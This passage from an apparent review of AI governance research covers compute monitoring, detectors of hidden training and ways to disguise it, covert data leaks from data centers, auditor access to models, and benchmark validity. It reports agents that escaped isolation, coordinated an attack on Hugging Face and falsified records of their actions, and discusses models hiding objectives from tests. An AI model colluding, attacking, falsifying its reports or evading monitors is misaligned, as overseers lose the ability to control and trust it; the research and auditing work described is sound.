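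- It is excludable, since a seller can refuse to deliver a chip but can hardly stop people from copying code or data.
- It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and operations.
- Its supply is concentrated, with a few companies dominating chip design, manufacturing and the machines that print the circuits.

They also warn that monitoring could invade privacy, leak commercial or strategic secrets, and concentrate power in whoever controls the chips. Monitoring could also fail, because better algorithms and hardware reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs, some dangerous specialized models already need few, and controls give people a reason to evade them. The authors recommend exempting small-scale computing and reviewing the controls regularly.

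The four properties make it easier to find chips than to learn what they are being used for. A data center that trains a banned model may have the same equipment as one that trains a permitted model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND and others, therefore divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work is what the operator says it is, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. Most proposals since Shavit's address only one or two of these tasks.

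### Sealed chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor. It could count operations, combine its count with those from other enclosures, and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure.

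If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the processor erases its secret signing key and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantees are "flexible" because the processor's rules are software, which the chip's owner or a group of governments could update.

This would avoid much of the work of checking transcripts afterward, but it requires an enclosure that can withstand a determined government. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they concede early versions may have to compromise on security.

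### Recognizing training from power and memory use

Other researchers are trying to monitor the chips that data centers already have. Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference and regularly updates the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses these differences to train a classifier, a program that sorts a chip's work into categories. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use, but has no access to the model or its data.

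They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. For five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to spot them. The classifier was right on 98.2% of the runs. In the hardest test, the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier and used a type of disguise that was not in the new version's training data. The new version caught 43% to 87% of the disguised training. When disguised training ran across several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it, which is encouraging because large models need many chips.

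The classifier also mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time. If a data center ran only inference on 10,000 chips, checking each chip once would raise about 300 false alarms. An inspector would need repeated warnings from the same chip before acting.

Robi Rahman works at MIRI, a nonprofit rather than a university, and Sabiha Tajdari is at the University of Virginia. MIRI has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training, so it has a stake in showing that such an agreement would be enforceable. The code for the experiments is public, so others can test the claims.

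The larger weakness is that an operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay a recording of harmless work while the chip trains a model. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped the inspector's own probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. Using five seconds of current measurements, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

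The best disguise was to train only a small set of added weights and hide each update among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during a weight update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne recorded a chip's supply current while it did permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different, so the program needed no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. When the program ran continuously and raised an alarm only after three of five successive windows were flagged, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within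 three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That is a very good result for one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

Kimpson found a more serious problem in the recording of permitted work. The program sets its alarm level so that about 5% of the windows in this recording exceed it. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the training counts as normal and the alarm level rises. With 18 windows of training added to 340 windows of permitted work, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training. No alarm warned the inspector, and a trial with openly declared training did not expose the fault either. Inspectors would therefore need to control what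 runs on the chip during the recording.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that remain usable when neither the chip nor the computer controlling it is trustworthy. Delays in computation and memory access still reveal patterns of use. But a regulator who can recognize training this way can't tell which model a chip is training or whether the model's total training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP. To find that out, the regulator still needs something like Shavit's transcripts.

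### Re-running inference bit for bit

An operator may declare that its chips run only inference. An inspector can test this by repeating some of the work, but the results may differ slightly because the order of additions affects the rounding, as it does when repeating training. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an operator can hide messages in the small differences or run altered software that does extra work.

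In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Naci Cankaya, also at MIRI, found that most of this variation is not random. Cankaya repeated inference with the same chip type, weights, software, division of work among chips, and number of requests processed together. The results matched to the last bit, except with some software for compressed weights that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

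An inspector can check a computation without using the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips. In one test on part of a language model, it predicted 71 million intermediate values without error.

The formula for inspecting chips also applies to inference records. If an operator falsifies 0.1% of them, checking 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could do this checking however much inference the operator runs. The experiments covered only Nvidia chips and only inference. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose versions that don't.

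### Fingerprinting a data center's traffic

Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the operator never declared. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building. Their approach builds on the "digital perimeters" in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative whose authors include Trager, Reuel and Bucknall. MIRI lists the 2026 paper as its own, but the team also includes researchers from RWTH Aachen University and an Oxford hardware governance lab.

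All data entering or leaving the data center would pass through a gateway, which hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector can later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data for checking in a secure facility. The gateway also overwrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

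Some information would still get out. An operator could fake hardware failures and use their timing as a code, but this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. The model's own answers are a much larger leak. If inspectors can check them only approximately, each token can carry about 0.1 hidden bits. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

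In this worst case, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact re-running would largely close this gap, so the two methods depend on each other. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Sites that nobody declared

Probes and gateways work only at sites that inspectors can enter. MIRI reported in 2026 that a developer could exceed every existing compute threshold with under $4 billion of hardware by spreading training over sites too small for regulators to track. This would be an unattractive way to train a model, but a government or a very rich company could afford it. Probes in large data centers would not help, so a regulator would depend on a register of chips, limits on unregistered hardware, and whistleblowers.

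Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are security features on chips, taps on network cables, and sensors such as power probes. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. These rely on people, need little new technology and could start soonest. Their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are, and nobody can measure either in a laboratory.

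### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The ratings come from one researcher's review of the literature. They include:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud providers' usage records, rough monitoring of power use, physical inspection |
| Near term | Registers of chips, software that checks a chip's location, workload classification that resists disguises |
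| Needs research and development | Counters on chips, proof of training, Petrie and colleagues' guarantees |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval |

Ansari's main conclusion is that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip mechanisms might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centers. Meanwhile, chip production may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to require the new hardware everywhere.

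The review also notes that no published study had given false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The experiments by Rahman, Gargiulo, Kimpson and their co-authors have since measured some. The results strengthen the case for workload classification but do not yet show that it is ready, because the tests with external probes used one chip.

### Privacy, tampering, cost and control

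The designers propose to protect privacy mainly by collecting hashes or electrical readings instead of models and data. This protection is incomplete. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that attackers have used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A probe sensitive enough to detect hidden training might also help an inspector steal a model, so a treaty would have to limit what the probe records and who sees it.

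The risk of tampering depends on the opponent. Ansari expects companies mostly to attack the software, which existing security features can make difficult. A state could open a chip and alter its circuits, but it would struggle to do this to thousands of chips, so inserting a hidden flaw at the factory would work better. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that leaves evidence of tampering, as the IAEA's methods do, over hardware that nobody can break.

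Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% increase in their computing costs much more readily than a 20% increase. A complete copy of a large model's weights can take up terabytes, and a transcript needs many copies. External probes work with existing chips but require access to the building and probably a continuous presence there.

The objection about control applies most strongly to hardware that can enforce a rule as well as check it. Petrie and colleagues' processor could block a chip from running without the latest update, which would give whoever writes the updates power over data centers worldwide. Countries that import chips would have good reason to reject such hardware. The IAEA, by comparison, can inspect a reactor but cannot shut it down remotely. Requiring several governments to approve each new rule would spread the power, but countries outside the group would still have none.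 Probes and repeated calculations avoid this problem because they only produce evidence, so governments could adopt them without accepting remote control of their chips.

### A trial in a working data center

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and for red teaming, in which a friendly team tries to defeat the system. The laboratory results are now good enough to justify a full trial. It would need to run for a few months in a commercial data center that has several thousand chips from more than one manufacturer and is doing ordinary customer work. Inspectors would install power probes and a traffic gateway, and re-run random samples of the declared work.

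An independent team with full control of the software would then hide training runs among the normal work. The team should know how the detectors work, be free to change tactics after each attempt, and have a chance to corrupt the reference recordings. The inspectors would not know when a run was taking place. If they caught all of 30 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident that the system catches at least 90% of runs like these. To show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they would have to catch all of about 300.

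The organizers should set passing marks in advance for the share of runs caught, the number of false alarms that require a visit, the loss of computing speed, and how much the inspectors could learn about customers' models. A detector that caught every run would still fail if its false alarms sent inspectors to the building ten times a day.

Testing whether inspectors can detect hidden sites would need a separate exercise. The organizers could register several thousand chips with different owners, secretly move 1% of them to another building, and ask inspectors to detect the move using the register and 300 random visits.

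## How much access outsiders need to check an AI model

Inspectors have to examine a finished model to learn whether it deceives its users or helps people build weapons, even if they know what every chip in a data center has done. How well they can do that depends on what the developer lets them see. Auditors generally want more access, and developers resist because model weights and training methods are among their most valuable property.

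### The levels of access

The usual vocabulary comes from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose 21 authors included computer scientists at MIT and a researcher at Harvard Law School. It adds two levels to black-box and white-box access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own requests | Does the model refuse a given list of dangerous requests? |
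| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations (the intermediate numbers in a calculation) | How close did the model come to answering a request it refused? |
| White-box | The weights, all activations, and permission to fine-tune | Does a dangerous ability survive beneath the safety training? |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, logs, internal test results and help from staff | Did the developer know about a fault, and what did it do? |

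The first three are cumulative. Outside-the-box access is separate, since an auditor could read a company's internal reports without ever touching the model.

Other authors use the same words differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists it as outside-the-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means access to a system's logs but not to the model's internals. A contract or law that promises "grey-box access" should therefore list the operations it allows.

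### The argument against black-box audits

A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but finding no fault proves much less. If 10,000 random requests produce no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. A service handling 100 million similar requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day. Random requests would also almost never reveal a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger.

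White-box access makes it much faster to find inputs that cause a model to fail. Suppose an auditor wants to find a tiny change to a photograph that makes a model misidentify it. With the weights, a single backward pass gives the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. Without the weights, the auditor could estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has about 150,000 values, so the simplest version of this method needs about 150,000 queries for each step. Text is harder to attack because the auditor can't change a word by a tiny amount, but gradients still help identify which tokens to try.

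Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an open model, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. This is good evidence that access to gradients is valuable, but it also means that black-box auditors can get some of the same benefit by developing attacks on open-weight models.

When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, an auditor who can only chat with it cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has only learned to withhold it. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test this, because a small number of harmful examples can be enough to remove the safeguards. The test also shows what a thief could do with the weights, or a customer with permission to fine-tune.

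An auditor might also want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it doesn't. An auditor with access to the model's activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is liberal or conservative. If every classifier the auditor tries fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although the classifiers may just be poor.

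Access to internal documents and training data also helps outsiders check a model. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Auditors who can read a company's internal test results know what it has already tried and can spend their time on something else.

Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public unjustified confidence. Their evidence mostly compares techniques, however. It shows that an attack using gradients beats one without them, but not that an auditor with the model's weights would reach a different verdict.

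### What more access achieves in experiments

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the necessary minimum. It works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and tests the system as people will use it. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access.

Sarah Cen, now at Carnegie Mellon, has since tried to measure this with a student and Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how many of the audited model's layers a probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then measured how well it did.

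The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Across 1,650 small classifiers, making more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Seeing more layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different question. A probe with access only to yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. The probe's score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to the model's raw score raised the probe's score by 0.08 on average, access to the last layer added another 0.06, and access to the first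 layer another 0.05. Access determined whether the probe could beat guessing because the developer had chosen false answers that looked plausible.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On the same scale, probes that read only the text and token probabilities of 3,000 replies scored 0.90. Probes given one internal layer scored 0.92 with 100 replies and 0.98 with 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing on average, so an auditor may need access to far fewer than all the layers for this test.

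These scores are for the type of lie the probes were trained on, in which the models were told to deceive. On new types of lies, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one of these types, the scores for two of the models were close to chance. Extra training data often made the probes worse at detecting new types of lies.

The experiments used probes that read a model's activations. They did not test fine-tuning the model, attacking it with gradients or consulting its developer's documents, the techniques that Casper and colleagues emphasize most. Goyal and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in it, while a team with only API access did not. That is closer to a real audit, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show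 which made the difference.

### Why developers limit access

Companies fear that an auditor, or someone who hacks one, will steal the weights. Even an interface that never hands over the file can leak them. In simplified form, a layer multiplies a list of incoming numbers *x* by a grid of weights *W* to produce the output

*y* = *Wx*.

An auditor who can record *x* and *y* for many tokens can arrange them as the columns of two grids, *X* and *Y*, and solve for the weights:

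*W* = *YX*^−1.

For a layer with 8,000 inputs, about 8,000 suitable tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article, would in principle be enough to recover the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore say that forbidding auditors to copy the weights is not enough to protect them. They add that such a ban isn't always necessary, because sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous.

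Trade secrets are harder to protect because an auditor can remember them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry information to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information that companies consider secret.

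Access to logs can also expose users' private conversations, and people could use a model without safeguards to cause harm. These risks are reasonable grounds for limiting which outsiders get access and what they can take away, but weaker grounds for excluding everyone, since companies already trust thousands of employees with similar information. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than outsiders, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. They also point out that companies have a self-interested reason to refuse access, since an audit may reveal poor performance or careless management.

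### Interfaces, enclaves and visits

Structured access lets outsiders run particular tests without giving them the model. In 2023, Bucknall and Trager studied what kinds of access researchers needed and suggested that developers provide them through research APIs, which offer more functions than the ordinary commercial interface. In the fullest version, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

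In one design, the auditor gets a mock model and mock data, writes a test that works on them, and submits the code for the developer to run on the real model. The developer can first check the code for attempts to copy the weights. Someone also has to settle disputes over rejected tests, because the developer could otherwise block an embarrassing one by calling it a security risk.

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer that runs agreed code on data its operator cannot read. An auditor could use one to test a model while the weights stay encrypted outside it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, think this is feasible for some internal tests on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above 400 billion, they think it would currently take too much extra computation.

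The remaining option is for the auditor to work at the developer's offices. In August 2026, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They were investigating how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

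The investigators could not have learned this by querying a model from outside. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and in about 7% of those they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. But OpenAI and the investigators had limited the work to seven questions, and Goyal and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment. They wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

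### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can use the public version of a model without the company's invitation, but many useful tests break its terms of service. Researchers have to try to get around a safeguard to find out whether it works. The company may see this as misuse, and it can close their accounts or threaten to sue.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT, Peter Henderson of Princeton and their co-authors proposed a safe harbor for such work. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Losing an account can end a project long before any lawsuit begins.

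In a 2025 follow-up, Longpre and a larger group called for a standard way to report flaws that researchers find, company programs that accept reports about a wide range of problems, and a shared system for passing those reports on. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so reporting it to one company may leave the others exposed. Software security has had similar arrangements for many years.

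The safe harbor proposal has made some progress in Europe. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to give independent evaluators free access for research on systemic risks, and not to retaliate against those who follow its conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and companies still decide which applicants to accept. A safe harbor also protects only researchers' existing access, so it makes black-box testing safer but doesn't give them access to a model's internals.

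### What laws demand and what outsiders can verify

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu of the company Lexsi Labs tried to measure the gap between the access outsiders need to check AI models and the access they get. They compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they recorded what developers are supposed to show, what would have to be true inside the model, what evidence is acceptable, and what access that evidence depends on. They then compared this with the access that four organizations routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025: the UK's AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

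| Cell | Meaning | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and amber | Outsiders can routinely check some claims | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Amber | Outsiders could check claims partially with structured access | 16, including the AI Act's rules on models with systemic risk |
| Red | Checking needs access that outsiders do not routinely have | California's SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems |
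| No color | Not rated | A UN resolution |

Seth and Sankarapu conclude that each of these instruments assumes something outsiders cannot verify. Black-box tests are enough to support claims about bias or about an ability that a model has, but they cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing produces the same test results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to distinguish between these two kinds of claim and evaluators to test models' internals as well as their behavior.

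The table's coding is less reliable than it appears. The researchers checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal text, and they mention four red rows although the table has three. The red rating for SB 53 is the most doubtful. They list the evidence the law accepts as behavioral tests and documents, which some outside evaluators already receive. They rate it red because they read it as requiring developers to establish that a model has no hidden objectives, whereas it mainly requires companies to publish how they manage serious risks. They also write that the law has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

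Their point about hidden objectives does not depend on the coding, although it is too strong if concealment sometimes fails. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a black-box test would expose 60% of such models. If the model passes, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%.

The test is useful but far from a guarantee. If models became so good at concealment that the test exposed none of them, the chance would still be 10% after a model passed.

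Internal tests have a similar weakness. Seth and Sankarapu propose that a probe should score at least 0.95 on concealment scenarios it was not trained on. The probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiments would fail that standard, as they averaged 0.67 on new types of lies. Better probes may exist, but white-box access currently gives auditors more ways to find deception without letting them certify that a model is free of it.

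### Who gets in

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of testing groups, responded with a letter asking every frontier company to welcome evaluators in the same way. More than 100 experts signed it, according to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). One of them, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who formerly led a team at Anthropic, said evaluators need deep access and protection from retaliation.

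Both companies promised evaluators editorial independence, but Reuters reported in October that they had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator who wants another contract a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The commitment, as Stan lists it, does not specify how much access the auditor must get, so a company could meet it by hiring an accounting firm to read its safety policies.

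The EU AI Act gives officials much firmer rights. The Commission can request access to a model, including its source code, and independent experts can evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf. An academic could be one of those experts, but the Act gives universities no general right to examine a model.

Academics mostly lack inside access to closed models. The four organizations in Seth and Sankarapu's comparison are not universities, and neither are METR and Redwood. Anthropic's partner for embedded evaluation is the consulting firm Accenture. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes external researchers as often relying on black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* found that even this depends on the developer's discretion. University groups have full white-box access only to open-weight models. They can develop audit methods on those, as Goyal and colleagues did,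 but someone else usually has to apply the methods to the leading closed models.

### Comparing auditors on the same model

The dispute over access is mostly about facts that an experiment could establish. A developer or government institute would take copies of a large model and plant known faults in them, such as a backdoor, a hidden objective and a dangerous ability that safety training has covered up. It would then randomly assign audit teams to different levels of access. Teams would have equal time and computing power, except for some black-box teams, which should get a much larger budget to test whether extra queries can replace access to the internals. Other teams should get documents but no weights, to separate the two advantages that the 2025 auditing game combined.

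The trial would have to be fairly large. If black-box teams found a fault in 50% of audits and white-box teams in 80%, about 40 audits at each level of access would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 70% and 80%, it would take nearly 300 at each level. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the difference will vary by kind of fault, so the organizers should report each kind separately.

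Researchers should use the same trial to measure how much access puts developers' secrets at risk. After each audit, a separate team would try to rebuild the weights or work out the developer's training methods from everything the auditors had obtained. If access to one internal layer let auditors find most of the faults while revealing almost none of the secrets, developers would have little reason to refuse it and auditors little reason to demand more.

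## Whether evaluations measure what regulators ask about

An auditor with full access to a model still needs a test that measures the right property. Regulators applying the AI Act ask about systemic risk, but a test result is much narrower, such as the share of 200 questions a model answered correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Many AI tests have little evidence of construct validity, and the evidence is often weakest for the tests that matter most to regulators.

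### From a legal concept to a number

Social scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, because nobody can observe ideology or democracy directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft Research, the University of Michigan and Stanford, apply social science methods to AI. They separate four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term, and the systematized concept is one explicit definition of it. The instrument is the test, including its graders and its rules for adding up scores. The measurement is the resulting number.

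The main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, perhaps women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use linguistics and psychology to list visible signs of demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease, and define the amount of demeaning text as the number of times these patterns occur. They decide who will do the counting only after they have this definition. Linguists recognize the patterns, members of the groups know how such remarks feel, and online workers are cheap but may need more training. Even a careful definition can have gaps, and a colleague might notice, for instance, that the list leaves out common slurs.

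In an earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observed that machine learning researchers seem to go straight from a broad concept to a test. This excludes most other people, because a lawyer or a disability group can debate whether a concept's definition should cover slurs, but few of them can critique a scoring script.

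The same chain runs from a statute to a score. Suppose a law tells developers to assess whether a model would seriously help a novice make a biological weapon:

| Step | A possible choice | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | "Serious help" to a novice | The legislature never said how much help is serious |
| Definition | Novices with the model complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as novices with a search engine | It leaves out help with planning or buying materials |
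| Test | 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems | The definition is about people doing a task, but the test has a model answering alone |
| Score | 80 correct | Chance and the software around the model both affect it |
| Conclusion | The model needs stronger safeguards | The model may behave differently in use |

An ML group can repair the score without help from anyone else, but the definition needs lawyers too.

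### What audits of benchmarks have found

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices. Most did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant, and most made their results hard to replicate.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger review led from Oxford, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Filtering with keywords and a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Nearly all of the relevant papers were recent. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and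 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In one of the review's examples, some benchmarks reuse questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so the numbers are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers in the review, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but 16% is low enough that this hardly affects the conclusion about statistics. The review covers published academic benchmarks, not the private tests that companies and government institutes run.

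A paper can omit evidence of validity and still describe a good test. To find out, somebody has to run the tests and compare them, which Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The team included Wallach and Daniel Ho, who also worked on the access experiments. They reasoned that two tests of the same property should put models in roughly the same order. Rank correlation measures this. With no ties, it is

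ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Suppose five models come 1st to 5th on one bias test. If they come 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on another, ρ is 0.8. If they come 3rd, 5th, 1st, 4th and 2nd, it is −0.3, and the two tests can hardly be measuring one thing.

Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently produced similar results, but many safety benchmarks did not. Correlations among tests labeled as measuring bias, refusal of dangerous requests or detection of unsafe content were often near zero or negative. The scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching, or another model acting as judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than the concept they were meant to measure.

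When companies release a new model, the only bias result they publish is often its accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). When regulators see a higher score from one model to the next, the gain may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias.

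Weak agreement between the tests doesn't prove that they are bad, because "bias" may cover several things that vary independently, as the five signs in a newborn's Apgar score can. Legislators would still have a problem, because if the law only says "test for bias", a developer can choose whichever test makes its model look best.

### How much of a score is chance

Even a valid test would give a somewhat different score with different questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% interval is roughly

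*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88%. A rival's score of 85% falls inside that range. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −5 to +15, so the rival could be the worse model. Detecting a true 5-point gap four times out of five would take about 900 questions per model.

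When two models answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right help show which model is better. If the first model alone is right on 10 questions and the second alone is right on 15, the second may look better. But if the models were equally accurate, those 25 questions would split at least this unevenly about 42% of the time.

These calculations assume that the questions are a random, independent sample of the subject. Ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages, so the real uncertainty is often larger than calculated. A longer test reduces only sampling error. With 10,000 multiple-choice questions, a score of 80% would be accurate to within a percentage point, but it would not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

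### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scores depend heavily on the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes the harness as the software around a model that controls which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests.

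OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its scores tripled when the software kept the earlier reasoning and summarized old material instead of cutting it off (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*). ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replied that using one setup for every company keeps the comparison fair.

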